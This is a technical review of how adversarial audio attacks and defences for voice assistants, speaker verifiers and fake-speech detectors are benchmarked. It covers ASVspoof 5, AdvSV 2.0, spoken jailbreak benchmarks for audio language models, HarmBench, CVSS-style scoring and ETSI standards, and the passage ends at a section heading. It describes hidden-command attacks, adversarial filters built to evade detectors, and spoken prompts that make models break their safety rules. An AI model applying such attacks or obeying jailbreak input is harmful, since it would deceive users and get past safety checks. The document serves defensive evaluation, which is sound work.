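Companies update their voice assistants, so an attack that worked when researchers published it may fail a few years later. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested six attack techniques on commercial products including Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa, Bixby and Cortana. Many older attacks did much worse than their reputation suggested.

One set of noise-like hidden commands fooled online transcription services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft with at least nine of ten files. When played through a loudspeaker, the same commands succeeded at most twice in ten attempts on any assistant. Devil's Whisper, an attack that hides commands in music, succeeded with all ten files on Google's and Microsoft's services but failed in every over-the-air attempt on all five assistants. The SMACK attack did better over the air, succeeding four times out of ten on Google Home and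 three times on Siri.

It is difficult to tell how much of this was due to updates, because the researchers used their own loudspeaker and room and had no old versions of the products for comparison. For Siri and Bixby, they also had to use Devil's Whisper clips designed for other systems. When they mixed ordinary spoken commands with the same music at the same power, the assistants recognised all of them, so the music alone did not explain the failures. However, zero successes in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level.

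Some of the resistance had a drawback for users. Siri and Bixby withstood most attacks but also responded poorly to their owners in noisy conditions. When the owner's wake-up command was only 5 dB louder than the noise, Siri responded 20% of the time and Bixby never did, compared with 70% for Google's assistant.

Changes in commercial systems can make a new defence look better than it is. In 2025, *MetaGuardian* reported that its attachment blocked every Devil's Whisper attempt at two metres, the distance at which earlier work had found a 90% success rate. The test devices included an iPhone, a HomePod and an Amazon Echo. Wang and colleagues had found that the same attack failed on Siri and Alexa without the attachment. *MetaGuardian* lists the devices as compatible with the attack but gives no success rates for these devices without the attachment.

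Updates can also introduce new weaknesses. The 2023 results do not cover assistants built on audio language models, which Liu and colleagues often attacked successfully in 2026. A useful test of a commercial product therefore records the date and software version and measures the attack with and without the defence on the same day.

### When a narrow test is enough

A defence does not need to stop every attack to be useful, and no study can test everything. Prescott and colleagues used half as many recordings for their adaptive attacks to limit the computation, and the SpeakerGuard study left out many combinations of attack and defence for a similar reason. Researchers can reasonably argue that a narrow test is legitimate if they state a realistic threat model.

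This argument is convincing when the threat model limits what attackers can do. People outside a company usually cannot inspect its speaker verification model, and according to Wang and colleagues, commercial systems return only a decision to accept or reject a voice. Adding random noise could be worthwhile against such attackers, even though someone with full access could overcome it. *MetaGuardian* makes a similar argument about close-range ultrasonic attacks, which need equipment that people nearby would probably notice.

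The argument is much weaker when the threat model only describes what attackers have done so far. A defence against waveform perturbations does not stop attackers from changing speech features instead. It is also risky to assume that attackers will not know about the defence, because they can read the paper that describes it or buy the product and experiment with it.

Researchers sometimes defend a narrow test by saying it is harder than real life. The SpeakerGuard researchers used only audio files because, they argued, playing an adversarial perturbation through the air would weaken it. This argument is reasonable for a perturbation of fixed size, but it would be wrong for detectors of synthetic speech, because Müller and colleagues found that replay made the fakes harder to detect.

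Tests also need to include harmless speech, whatever the threat model, because a defence can raise false alarms when there is no attacker. The maker of a defence for one model of phone can reasonably skip tests on other microphones, but still has to test the defence on speakers who cover the range of accents and ages among that phone's users.

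## Shared benchmarks that exist

The organisers of a shared benchmark choose the recordings, attacks and scoring method for everyone who proposes a defence. Without a shared benchmark, readers can only compare published figures. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025) did this for 86 studies in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, but they caution that the figures come from different datasets, models and measures. They argue for standard threat models.

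Each existing benchmark covers part of the problem. SpeakerGuard supplies common attacks and defences for speaker recognition. Alavi and Williamson's comparison tests quality scores instead of defences. ASVspoof 5, the largest benchmark discussed here, tests whether systems can reject fake voices.

### The fixed parts of ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof is a series of public competitions in detecting speech that a program has generated, or converted from another person's voice, to imitate a particular speaker. The first took place in 2015, and the fifth, in 2024, was the first to include adversarial attacks. Wang, Delgado and colleagues covered the fifth competition in three papers. *ASVspoof 5* (2024) sets out the rules and scores, a second paper with the same main title (2025) describes the database, and a third (2026) analyses the results of 53 teams.

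Earlier editions relied mainly on about 100 speakers recorded in a studio. The new edition uses crowdsourced speech from almost 2,000 volunteers who read audiobooks aloud at home or in an office, each with their own equipment. The organisers also invited outside specialists to contribute attacks. They used eight attacks for the training set, eight for the development set and 16 for the final test. No speaker or attack appears in more than one set, so a detector can't succeed just by memorising the voices or attacks it was trained on.

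The organisers also set the forms of compression used in the final test, from MP3 to a neural codec. For a fifth of the test recordings, they made an uncompressed version and a compressed version for each form, so researchers can separate the effect of compression from differences between recordings.

Teams chose how to design their systems, how to vary the training data and how many detectors to combine. In the closed condition, they could train detectors only on the supplied recordings. In the open condition, they could add other data and use large pre-trained speech models, as long as the models had not been trained on the test speakers or recordings. The closed condition is better for comparing designs because teams can't win by collecting more data, but the open condition is closer to what a company would do.

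The organisers spent much of their effort removing accidental clues to whether a recording was fake. For example, some speech generators always scale their output to the same peak level. A detector could score well by recognising that level, then fail when an attacker changed the volume. The organisers found five such clues, including the length of the silence before and after the speech. They rescaled and trimmed the development and test recordings and cut them to between 4 and 10 seconds. Genuine and fake recordings then had nearly the same distributions on all five measures. The organisers left the clues in the training set to encourage teams to build detectors that don't depend on them.

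*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) makes two other criticisms of ASVspoof 5. Crowdsourcing makes labels and origins harder to verify, and the organisers have only partly disclosed the attack methods, which makes the work harder to reproduce. They keep the attack-generation protocols private for ethical reasons but accept requests from researchers. Anyone can still test a detector on the published recordings, but it is harder to extend the benchmark with new attacks of the same kind.

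### Adversarial attacks without a listening test

Seven of the 16 attacks in the final test of ASVspoof 5 are adversarial. Each applies a filter to speech that is already fake, either to get it past a detector or to make a speaker verification system accept it as the target's voice. Unlike most of the adversarial audio in earlier sections, these attacks don't have to preserve an innocent recording or hide a command. A good result on ASVspoof 5 is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop an altered song from unlocking a door.

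To avoid the cost of recruiting listeners, the organisers used a neural network that estimates the mean opinion score. They then calculated the equal error rate for separating fake speech from genuine speech using this estimate alone. A rate near 50% means the two have about the same estimated quality, and a rate near zero means the fakes almost always score worse.

The table shows five of the adversarial attacks beside the same fake speech without the filter. A higher error rate for the speaker verifier or the detector is better for the attacker. The detector is AASIST, one of the two baseline detectors the organisers supplied.

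| Fake speech | Target of the filter | Verifier's error rate | Detector's error rate | Error rate from estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A17, generated | Detector | 45% → 34% | 16% → 50% | 43% → 9% |
| A17, generated | Both | 45% → 41% | 16% → 43% | 43% → 3% |
| A22, generated | Verifier | 28% → 37% | 18% → 27% | 30% → 5% |
| A25, converted | Verifier | 10% → 29% | 21% → 20% | 9% → 1% |
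| A26, converted | Verifier | 16% → 35% | 31% → 28% | 21% → 1% |

The filters generally worked on the systems they targeted, though the detector figures partly reflect the set-up, because the attackers had trained their filters against an AASIST detector. The filters also sharply lowered the estimated speech quality in every case. These estimates suggest that the filtering may be easy to notice, although the database paper introduces adversarial attacks in general as discreet perturbations. Only listeners could confirm this, because the network that estimated quality may not have been trained on this kind of distortion.

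On all seven adversarial attacks, the quality estimate separated fake from genuine speech better than either baseline detector. Over all 16 attacks, its error rate was 27%, compared with 29% and 36% for the baselines, although nobody had trained it to detect fakes. It failed on the most natural-sounding generated speech, so it would make a poor defence by itself. But a competition that ranks detectors on these attacks may partly reward them for picking up poor sound quality, which a more careful attacker would avoid.

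The attacks were not adaptive either. Contributors could test their fakes on substitute systems the organisers provided, and some used the results to strengthen their attacks, but nobody designed an attack against the systems the teams entered.

### One score for the verifier and the detector

One of the competition's two tracks tests detectors alone. The other tests complete systems that must accept the claimed user and reject both strangers and fakes. A complete system can make three kinds of error, and the organisers combine them in a single number called the architecture-agnostic detection cost function:

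joint score = 1.58 × share of genuine attempts rejected + 0.16 × share of strangers accepted + 0.84 × share of fakes accepted

A lower score is better. The weights come from an imagined telephone service. The organisers assume that, of every 10,000 attempts to get in, 9,405 come from the claimed user, 95 from a stranger using their own voice and 500 from an attacker with a fake. The penalty is 1 for rejecting the user and 10 for accepting a stranger or a fake. A system that accepted everybody would therefore have a total penalty of 95 × 10 + 500 × 10 = 5,950. Dividing every penalty by 5,950 gives the weights, so accepting everybody scores 1.

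Here are three invented systems:

| System | Genuine attempts rejected | Strangers accepted | Fakes accepted | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice check alone | 2% | 1% | 40% | 0.37 |
| Voice check with a detector | 8% | 1% | 5% | 0.17 |
| Voice check with a stricter detector | 20% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.33 |

The second system rejects 752 genuine attempts and accepts about one stranger and 25 fakes. Its weighted errors add up to 752 + 9.5 + 250, or about 1,012 units, which is 0.17 of 5,950. The stricter detector stops most of the remaining fakes but rejects so many genuine attempts that it is nearly as bad overall as having no detector.

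A detector's own error rate would not reveal this, because it doesn't measure how the voice check behaves. A detector also can't improve the joint score by catching a fake that the voice check would have rejected anyway for sounding too unlike the user. This avoids a problem with *MetaGuardian*'s protection success rate, which counted attacks that would have failed without the defence.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that one attempt in 20 is fake. If only one in 10,000 were fake and the number of strangers stayed the same, the voice check alone would have a penalty of about 212 units and the version with a detector about 802, so the ranking of the first two systems would reverse. An assistant in an ordinary home may be closer to the second case, and a bank's telephone line that criminals often target may be closer to the first. If researchers publish the three error rates as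 well as the joint score, readers can recalculate the score for their own circumstances.

### The competition's results

The organisers' speaker verifier alone had a joint score of 0.69, and adding the AASIST baseline detector improved it only to 0.68. The best entry scored 0.28 in the closed condition and 0.08 in the open one. The large improvement in the open condition came mainly from speech models trained on huge collections of recordings, so it is not evidence of a better detector design.

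Pre-trained models narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary fakes in the track for detectors alone, but adversarial attacks generally remained harder to detect. The best equal error rate in that track was 8.6% in the closed condition and 2.6% in the open one.

The MaryTTS attack joins short pieces of the target's real speech, a method that long predates neural speech generation. It raised the speaker verifier's error rate to 50%, the highest of any attack. It was also the hardest attack to detect in the closed condition, though among the easiest in the open condition. A benchmark that included only the latest attacks would not have shown this vulnerability to an older method.

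The competition also exposed a problem with how researchers choose thresholds. The main scores in both tracks use the threshold that gives the best result on the test recordings, which nobody could know in advance. In the detector track, the organisers also calculated the cost at a threshold fixed beforehand. The winning entry in the open condition had a cost of 0.075 at the best threshold and 1.0 at the fixed one. Its scores all lay between 0 and 1, above the fixed threshold of about −0.64, so it accepted every recording. The third-placed entry had a cost of 0.094 at the best threshold, almost the same as the second, and its cost rose only to 0.138 at the fixed one.

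The winner was not necessarily a bad detector, since its results improved dramatically when the organisers converted its scores to the expected scale with a simple formula. But someone who installed it as submitted, with the fixed threshold, would have had no protection. The same gap could exist in any study that reports only an equal error rate.

After the competition, the organisers invited the teams behind the top five open-condition detectors to test them on other collections of speech, and four teams accepted. The tests used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings from each collection.

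| Test recordings | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone speech | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed speech | 10.6–14.9% |
| In-the-Wild, online recordings of public figures | 6.9–14.7% |

The detectors did worse on fakes from 2015 than on much newer ones, so the age of the technology can't explain the differences. The detectors had probably adapted to the speech and processing in ASVspoof 5. Performance may drop more than the table suggests, because an equal error rate lets each detector use a different ideal threshold for each collection. A rank in a shared competition is good evidence that one detector beats another on that competition's recordings, but weak evidence of how either would perform elsewhere.

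Wang, Delgado and colleagues acknowledge that the speech is all English and mostly sounds like someone reading a book. Neural codecs also leave traces in genuine speech similar to those in generated speech, so a detector that relies on these traces may start rejecting ordinary callers as phones and calling software adopt such codecs.

### Adversarial audio through real loudspeakers

ASVspoof 5 feeds recordings directly into the system instead of playing them through a loudspeaker. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdvSV 2.0, a dataset of about 630,000 adversarial recordings, or 800 hours, designed to make a speaker verifier accept one person as another. About 93% of them were played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a phone's microphone.

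The researchers chose the original speech, four speaker verifiers, four attack methods, three loudspeakers costing $50 to $300, and three phones costing $310 to $900. They made all the recordings in a soundproof studio, with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. Users of the dataset can choose the detector and how to train it.

Playback affected the verifiers very differently. When the attacker had full access to the verifier, every attack worked if the audio was given to the verifier as a file. Over the air, the average success rate fell to 33.5% for a verifier called RawNet but stayed at 100% for another, ECAPA. Even for RawNet, the rate ranged from 22% to 48% depending on the combination of loudspeaker and phone, and the most expensive equipment did not give the highest rate. An attack designed for playback doubled RawNet's average to 66.9%. Testing a defence with a single verifier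 or phone could therefore give a misleading picture of how dangerous these attacks are.

The paper also proposes a detector that learns only from genuine speech and flags anything too different from it. Its equal error rate was 11.2%, compared with 19.8% for an earlier method that checks whether cleaning a recording changes the verifier's score. The earlier method missed 30% of attacks, which the researchers attribute to its assumption that the attacker targeted the same verifier it uses.

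The new detector wrongly flagged 11.3% of genuine recordings overall, but the rate was 2.6% for audiobooks and 19.9% for recordings from YouTube, which have background noise and sometimes several voices. The audio a voice assistant picks up in a kitchen is probably more like the YouTube recordings. Even at the overall rate, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real if one command in 10,000 were an attack.

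The test's design raises a further doubt, because most of the adversarial recordings had been played through a loudspeaker, while the genuine ones came straight from existing collections. The detector may therefore have learned, at least in part, to recognise playback instead of the perturbation. The ASVspoof organisers tried to remove accidental clues of this kind. Playing genuine speech through the same loudspeakers and phones would settle the question.

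AdvSV 2.0 does not measure whether listeners notice the perturbation. Wang, Lei and colleagues limited each sample of it to 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1 and assumed that this would keep it inaudible. That limit is twice the size of the perturbation in the earlier worked example, which was already as loud as the background between words. The attacks targeted the speaker verifiers without accounting for the detectors, so they were not adaptive.

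### Speech recognition and audio language models

Unlike these two benchmarks, *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans Noguero and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a system understood the words. It tests speech recognisers under 114 conditions, including noise, echo, accents and adversarial perturbations. The conditions and scoring are fixed, and researchers supply the recogniser. Larger models tended to perform better, but accuracy differed between English and Spanish and between male and female speakers.

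The benchmark uses estimates of speech quality to allow for the difficulty of each condition, so an error on badly damaged speech counts for less than an error on speech that still sounds good. This is a sensible use of the estimates, but it doesn't test whether anybody would notice a perturbation. The benchmark is also more useful for comparing recognisers than defences, because adversarial audio is only a small part of it.

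AJailBench, which Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Audio Jailbreak*, tests whether spoken requests can make audio language models break their safety rules. It contains 1,495 spoken prompts in ten categories of forbidden content, and a set of altered versions meant to keep the same meaning. None of the tested models consistently resisted all the attacks.

AJailBench tested no defences, so it can't yet show which protection works best or how many harmless requests it would block. Preserving a prompt's meaning also doesn't make it hard to notice. Whether people notice the prompt matters more when an outsider is trying to control somebody else's assistant than when the attacker is the user.

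### What standardisation fixed for text

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a shared benchmark for both attacks on chatbots and defences against them. It put 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences through the same tests. Previously, researchers who tried to make chatbots produce harmful text used different requests, models and ways of judging success.

The benchmark fixed how much of the chatbot's answer counts, a setting that had received little attention. Changing the length of the answer could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, even with the same attack and model. Playback volume, which many studies don't report, could similarly affect results for adversarial audio.

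HarmBench also uses different programs to judge answers during attack development and in the final scoring, so that a method can't score well by exploiting the quirks of the program it was developed against. Audio researchers could apply the same rule to quality scores. If an attack uses NISQA to choose its perturbations, researchers should score them with another measure, preferably a listening test.

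### Coverage

The table compares the five audio benchmarks on six points that matter when choosing a defence for a voice assistant. "Clean-speech cost" means how a defence affects people who are not attacking the system.

| Benchmark | Perception | Adaptive attackers | Over-the-air playback | Ultrasonic commands | Clean-speech cost | Commercial assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | Estimated quality only | No | No | No | Yes, genuine speech rejected | No |
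| AdvSV 2.0 | Size limit only | No | Yes, one studio and distance | No | Yes, false alarms | No |
| SpeakerGuard | Size measures and PESQ | Yes | No | No | Yes, accuracy on untouched speech | No |
| Speech Robust Bench | Estimated quality, used to adjust for difficulty | No | Not for adversarial audio | No | Yes, word error rate | No |
| AJailBench | No | No | No | No | No defences tested | No |

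None of the five benchmarks covers all six, and none includes a listening test of whether people notice the attack. Only SpeakerGuard tests defences against adaptive attackers, and only AdvSV 2.0 includes adversarial audio played through real loudspeakers. Running a defence on both would still not test it against an adaptive attack played over the air.

Ultrasonic commands are absent partly because files with 16,000 samples per second, like those in ASVspoof 5, can't contain ultrasound. A benchmark could instead distribute what a phone records during an ultrasonic attack, but those recordings would depend on that phone's microphone and couldn't be used to test hardware that blocks the sound before it reaches the microphone.

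Commercial assistants are missing because companies update them, and a benchmark's organisers can't keep them unchanged for years as they can a set of recordings.

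## What a common test protocol and official standards would require

In their 2024 survey, Xu and colleagues proposed a unified standard for voice-controlled systems, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to computer attacks, maintains CVSS. Security teams use it to help decide which software flaws to fix first.

### How CVSS turns ratings into a score

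In version 3.1 of CVSS, an analyst rates a flaw on eight short scales. Four describe how easy the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether it needs special conditions, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether the victim has to do something. Three more describe the harm to confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*). The last records whether the harm spreads to another system. Each rating stands for a number, and if the harm doesn't spread, the formula is

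ease = 8.22 × position × conditions × access × victim's involvement

harm = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*))

score = ease + harm, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If there is no harm, the score is zero.

Suppose a hidden command unlocks a front door, and the analyst treats the lock as part of the assistant. The attack needs no special conditions (0.77), no earlier access (0.85) and no help from the victim (0.85). It seriously harms integrity (0.56) but not confidentiality or availability, so the harm score is 3.6.

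The attacker's position is harder to rate, because the options describe computers and networks. If the analyst chooses "network" (0.85), perhaps because the command is hidden in a podcast, the score is 7.5, which is "high" in CVSS. Choosing "adjacent" (0.62) gives 6.5 and "physical" (0.2) gives 4.6, both "medium". A loudspeaker in the next room doesn't clearly fit any of these options. None of the eight scales covers whether anybody notices the attack.

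Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, replaced this formula with a table based on experts' rankings of 270 groups of ratings. A voice version would need similar work to decide, for example, how much worse an inaudible command is than an audible one.

### What a voice version would have to rate

Audibility is the hardest thing to add. An analyst can usually rate a software flaw from a technical description, but only a test with listeners can show whether people notice a sound. The rating would also have to specify which claim about perception it covers.

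Xu and colleagues judge an attack's performance by its success rate and its maximum effective distance. The distance is useful only if the playback level is also reported, because in open space a sound played 6 dB louder reaches the same level at twice the distance.

In their threat model, attackers may know the assistant's brand and model and own an identical device. The threat model separates attackers with full or partial knowledge of the assistant's internal model from those with none. A score for defences would also need to rate the attacker's knowledge of the defence separately, because an attacker can have that knowledge without any access to the assistant's software.

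The harm an attack can do depends on what the user has connected to the assistant. "Unlock the front door" does nothing in a home without a smart lock. CVSS lets an organisation adjust a score for its own circumstances, but few households would do this. A voice standard would therefore probably have to assume the most dangerous function the product supports.

### One score or a profile of results

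A single score is easy to use. Someone choosing between two smart speakers is unlikely to study a table of test results, and a regulator needs a clear line between passing and failing. A profile, which reports each result separately, is better for designers because it shows a defence's drawbacks as well as the attacks it stops.

In an invented example, a software filter for a smart speaker has a gentle setting and a strict one. The score is ten times the average of the share of fixed attacks that fail, the share of adaptive attacks that fail and the share of ordinary commands that work.

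| Result | No defence | Gentle setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that succeed | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| Adaptive attacks that succeed | 80% | 60% | 56% |
| Ordinary commands that work | 96% | 95% | 82% |
| Score out of 10 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The strict setting has the better score. But in a household that gives 20 commands a day, it would cause three to four failures daily, compared with one for the gentle setting. If ordinary commands counted for half of the score and each kind of attack for a quarter, the gentle setting would score 7.8 and the strict setting 7.6. No experiment can determine the right weights, because someone with a voice-controlled lock and someone who only sets kitchen timers have different priorities. The joint score in ASVspoof 5 has the same problem, because it depends on an assumed share of attacks.

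The score is also easy to game. Because the fixed attacks are published and don't change, a manufacturer could tune the gentle setting until only 2% of them succeeded. That would raise the score from 7.2 to 7.8, although 60% of adaptive attacks would still succeed.

Manufacturers can game a profile in a different way, by advertising its best row and leaving out the others. Profiles are harder to game only if the protocol fixes the rows and requires manufacturers to report all of them.

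Regulators could draw a clear line by setting a separate minimum requirement for each measure instead of averaging the results. If a rule allowed at most 10% of adaptive attacks to succeed and required at least 95% of ordinary commands to work, the gentle setting would fail the first requirement and the strict setting would fail both. Good results against old attacks could not make up for these failures. A shop label could then show a pass, with the full profile available to anyone who wanted it. CVSS already works partly this way, because FIRST asks people who publish a score to publish the ratings behind it.

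### A minimum protocol

Much of the physical procedure for a common test already exists. *Methods and procedures for evaluating performance of voice-controlled devices and functions* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, describes how to test whether assistants work properly in homes and cars. It includes no attacks, but a security protocol could use the same rooms, sound levels and measures.

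A study should first state its claim about what listeners perceive, such as "listeners cannot tell this clip from the original", and then use a listening test that matches it. An ABX test matches this example. Stating the claim in advance stops researchers from running several tests and reporting the one that favours them. The margin of error they choose determines how many answers they need from listeners.

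**Calibrated playback.** Without a known volume, nobody can repeat either the attack or the listening test. ETSI plays speech through a mouth simulator, a loudspeaker that spreads sound roughly as a human mouth does. It sets the speech to about 92 dB just in front of the lips, which is roughly 60 dB a metre away, the level of normal conversation. In noisy conditions, it raises the speech level by up to 8 dB, because people talk louder over noise.

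A mouth simulator is suitable for playing the user's commands, but attacks should be played through the kind of loudspeaker an attacker would use. Researchers should measure the attack's sound level both at the device and at the listener's position. If the loudspeaker is half a metre from the device and four metres from the owner, the direct sound is about 18 dB weaker at the owner's position than at the device. Echoes reduce this difference, but the attack could still be much harder for the owner to hear than a test next to the device would suggest.

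A common test protocol would require researchers to release the original and altered audio files, so that others could repeat the listening test or calculate measures missing from the paper. For tests over the air, it would also require recordings from the device's position and the listener's position. A reference tone of known level would let others restore the original volume.

**Success plotted against audibility.** Researchers should play each attack at several levels and measure both how often listeners notice it and how often it succeeds. In the invented example, suppose the fixed attacks in the table used clips that listeners noticed half the time. Quieter and louder versions might give these results for the gentle setting:

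| Listeners who notice | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 2% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 95% | 85% |

The defence forces the attacker to use sounds that most people notice, which is valuable protection, but a study that used only the loudest clips would conclude that the defence hardly works. The plot also prevents a defence from looking good just because it was tested on very quiet attacks.

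A study should report results for both fixed and adaptive attacks. Fixed attacks allow defences to be compared on the same audio, while adaptive attacks show whether a defence still works once the attacker adjusts to it. The study should also describe how much effort went into the adaptive attack, so that readers can tell if the test was weak.

To measure how much a defence worsens performance on clean speech, the same people should give the same ordinary commands with it on and off. ETSI recommends at least ten talkers and requires a balance of men and women with a wide range of pitch. It advises against mixing dialects in one test, so comparing accents would need a separate run for each.

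ETSI also scores each task from +2 (completed without extra commands) to −2 (the assistant did the wrong thing and the user couldn't cancel it). It recommends publishing the distribution of these scores because averages are ambiguous. An average of zero could mean that the assistant understood nothing, or that it did half the tasks perfectly and took a wrong action on the other half. For a security test, the second result is much worse.

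**False alarms per day.** A rate per recording means little to users, who experience false alarms over time. If a detector checks only commands, researchers can multiply its false alarm rate per command by a stated number of commands per day. A detector that listens continuously needs a longer test. ETSI's test for accidental activation exposes the device to 24 hours of speech, such as news or talk radio, and reports false activations per unit of time. The same method could work for security alarms, but one day is too short to show that they are rare. Even if none occurs in 24 hours, the true average could still be as high as three a day at the 95% confidence level. Showing at the same confidence level that the average is below one a week would take about 21 days without an alarm, or a week without one on three identical devices.

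A common protocol would test several devices in several positions, because microphones differ and people put devices in different places. ETSI's home test puts a smart speaker against a wall, in a kitchen corner partly behind a cabinet, and on a table in the middle of the room. The talker is between 1.3 and 5.2 metres away. Testers also turn the device by 120 and 240 degrees. An attack test should include the positions that favour the attacker, because an attacker needs only one position that works.

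A report should give the test date and the versions of the device's software and app. Assistants that run partly on a company's servers can change without a new version number, so researchers should also repeat a small set of ordinary commands and known attacks at the start and end of testing. A sudden change in those results would suggest that the company updated the assistant during the study.

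ETSI advises at least 60 trials for each condition if researchers want to draw conclusions about that condition alone. If no attack succeeds in 60 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5% at the 95% confidence level. With 20 attempts, it could be as high as about 14%.

### What the protocol would cost

ETSI's example plan for a smart speaker has 18 conditions with 20 commands each. At 30 seconds per command, it takes about three hours.

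A security test would take much longer. Three devices, four attacks and five playback levels, each with the defence on and off, make 120 conditions. At 60 trials per condition, that is 7,200 trials, or 60 hours at the same pace. An automated laboratory could manage that, but covering every position and room as well would multiply the time. A sensible compromise is to test all the levels in one position and the other positions at a single level.

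Listeners would have to judge 20 sounds, one for each attack and level. An equivalence test with a 60% margin needs at least 155 answers per sound, or 3,100 in total. At the $1 per question that Jin and colleagues paid, this would cost about $3,100, and more if each person judged many clips. Adaptive attacks are harder to budget for because they need skilled people and may need a new design for each defence. A shared library of adaptive methods, like the one in SpeakerGuard, would reduce this cost.

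### Closed products

Commercial assistants often don't reveal their transcripts, and ETSI notes that word error rate can't be measured without them. Testers can still see whether the assistant completed a task. ETSI suggests asking questions with a single right answer, such as the capital of Bolivia, so that a program can check the reply. To test attacks, testers can connect a dummy lock or calendar and record what happens to it.

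Two parts of the protocol may still require the manufacturer's help. Outsiders can't measure how much a built-in defence worsens recognition of clean speech unless they can turn it off, and they can't simulate an attacker with full access to the model. A certification laboratory could ask for a test version that lets it turn the defence off, and run the strongest attacks under a confidentiality agreement. Without that help, researchers should report the product's overall resistance instead of attributing it to a particular defence.

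### The risk of releasing attack audio

Anyone can play a released attack file without understanding how it works. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing harmless target commands, such as asking for the time, and by warning manufacturers before publication. They can also share working attacks on current products only with people who request them for research, as the ASVspoof organisers do with their attack-generation protocols. Harmless commands are an imperfect substitute for harmful ones, because some phrases may be easier to hide than others.

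Publishing every clip would weaken the benchmark, because a manufacturer could train its product to recognise those exact files and pass without stopping any new attack. The best arrangement is probably to publish one set for development and keep another secret for the official test, replacing the secret set regularly and publishing the old one once it is no longer in use.

### A European rule against hidden commands

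An official specification, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things; Requirements for Smart Voice-Controlled Devices* (2024), already addresses adversarial audio directly. It covers consumer devices with built-in voice assistants, but not industrial devices or assistants built into vehicles. Provision 7.13-1 requires a device to "filter out hidden voice commands and only respond to the human voice input". A note describes these as commands that the device can understand but people cannot, including sounds outside the range of human hearing, commands obscured by noise, and inputs created through adversarial machine learning.

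The provision doesn't set a detection rate or a method for testing the filter. ETSI supplies a form on which manufacturers can enter "Y" or "N" for each provision and add details. A manufacturer could enter "Y" whether its filter stops one old attack or most adaptive attacks. ETSI also produced no dedicated threat analysis for these devices, so the specification doesn't specify whether the filter has to withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

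Read literally, the requirement to respond only to human voices would also exclude people who speak through a speech-generating device, but an altered recording of a real person might still count as a human voice. The definition of a hidden command is broad enough to include a clearly spoken command in a language the user doesn't know, which no filter could identify from the sound alone.

A separate recommendation is that users should be able to turn on voice recognition so that the device responds only to them. This could help against a stranger's voice, but it is optional and also has no test.

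### The draft standard for the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law, sets security requirements for products with digital components. Most of its obligations, as adopted, apply from 11 December 2027. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), also called EN 304 631, is a draft standard that would give manufacturers one voluntary way to comply. It covers smart speakers and other internet-connected assistants that respond to natural language and provide access to services or control devices in the home.

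In July 2026, ETSI submitted the draft for a combined public enquiry and vote. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the finished standard, authorities will presume that products meeting it also meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The standard's wording could therefore affect many more products than a research benchmark would.

#### Authentication

The draft requires stronger identity checks for functions that can do more harm. Unlocking a front door fits the draft's description of high impact because it could lead to personal or financial harm. A high-impact command given through a physical interface, such as a microphone, requires a check of "normal" strength in a private home and "enhanced" strength in a shared area of a building. The requirement applies only if the assistant restricts who may do what, and the draft lets an assistant give all users the same permissions if its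 intended purpose justifies this.

If the assistant identifies people by a physical characteristic such as their voice, these limits apply:

| Strength | Strangers accepted, at most | Genuine users rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Normal | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Enhanced | 1 in 20,000 | 3 in 100 |
| Strong | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100 |

ETSI took the figures from an earlier specification for biometric checks on mobile devices. For the basic, normal and enhanced levels, the assessment criteria require the assessor to determine both error rates but don't specify how many attempts to make or whose voices to use. Showing with 95% confidence that a voice check accepts no more than 1 stranger in 20,000 would take about 60,000 independent attempts with no acceptances, a test few laboratories could run with live speakers.

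More importantly, a speaker verifier could meet the error limit for strangers who use their own voices and still accept most adversarial recordings. In AdvSV 2.0, every attack on one verifier succeeded over the air when the attacker had full access to that verifier. The standard would need a third limit, on how often attacks succeed.

At the normal level and above, the draft also requires protection against an attacker who intercepts a valid transmission and sends it again. This wording seems meant for network messages. It could reasonably cover a recording of the owner's voice, but it would not clearly cover newly made adversarial audio, which isn't a copy of anything valid. The basic level, which applies to medium-impact functions in a private home, has no such requirement.

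#### Input validation and amplification

The draft requires assistants to validate external data and reject anything that doesn't match an accepted pattern, giving an email address and a year of birth as examples. Adversarial audio would usually pass this check, because the file or signal is normal and the resulting transcript is a valid command. The rule may not even apply to sound, since ETSI defines data as information in digital form and sound becomes digital only inside the device.

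When validation can't prevent an incident, the draft also requires sanitisation, which means removing or changing dangerous parts of the input, such as database commands hidden in text. Cleaning audio before recognition could count as sanitisation, but manufacturers would have to infer that from the rule.

The clause on "amplification" is meant to stop attackers from using an assistant to multiply network traffic aimed at other systems. It does not concern microphones or loudspeakers.

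The draft is the document with legal weight, but its main list of technical requirements does not repeat the 2024 rule on hidden voice commands. The draft's references include neither the specification containing that rule nor ETSI's procedure for testing voice assistants. The rule has no accompanying test, and ETSI's procedure does not cover the attacks named in the rule.

#### Protections that don't depend on detection

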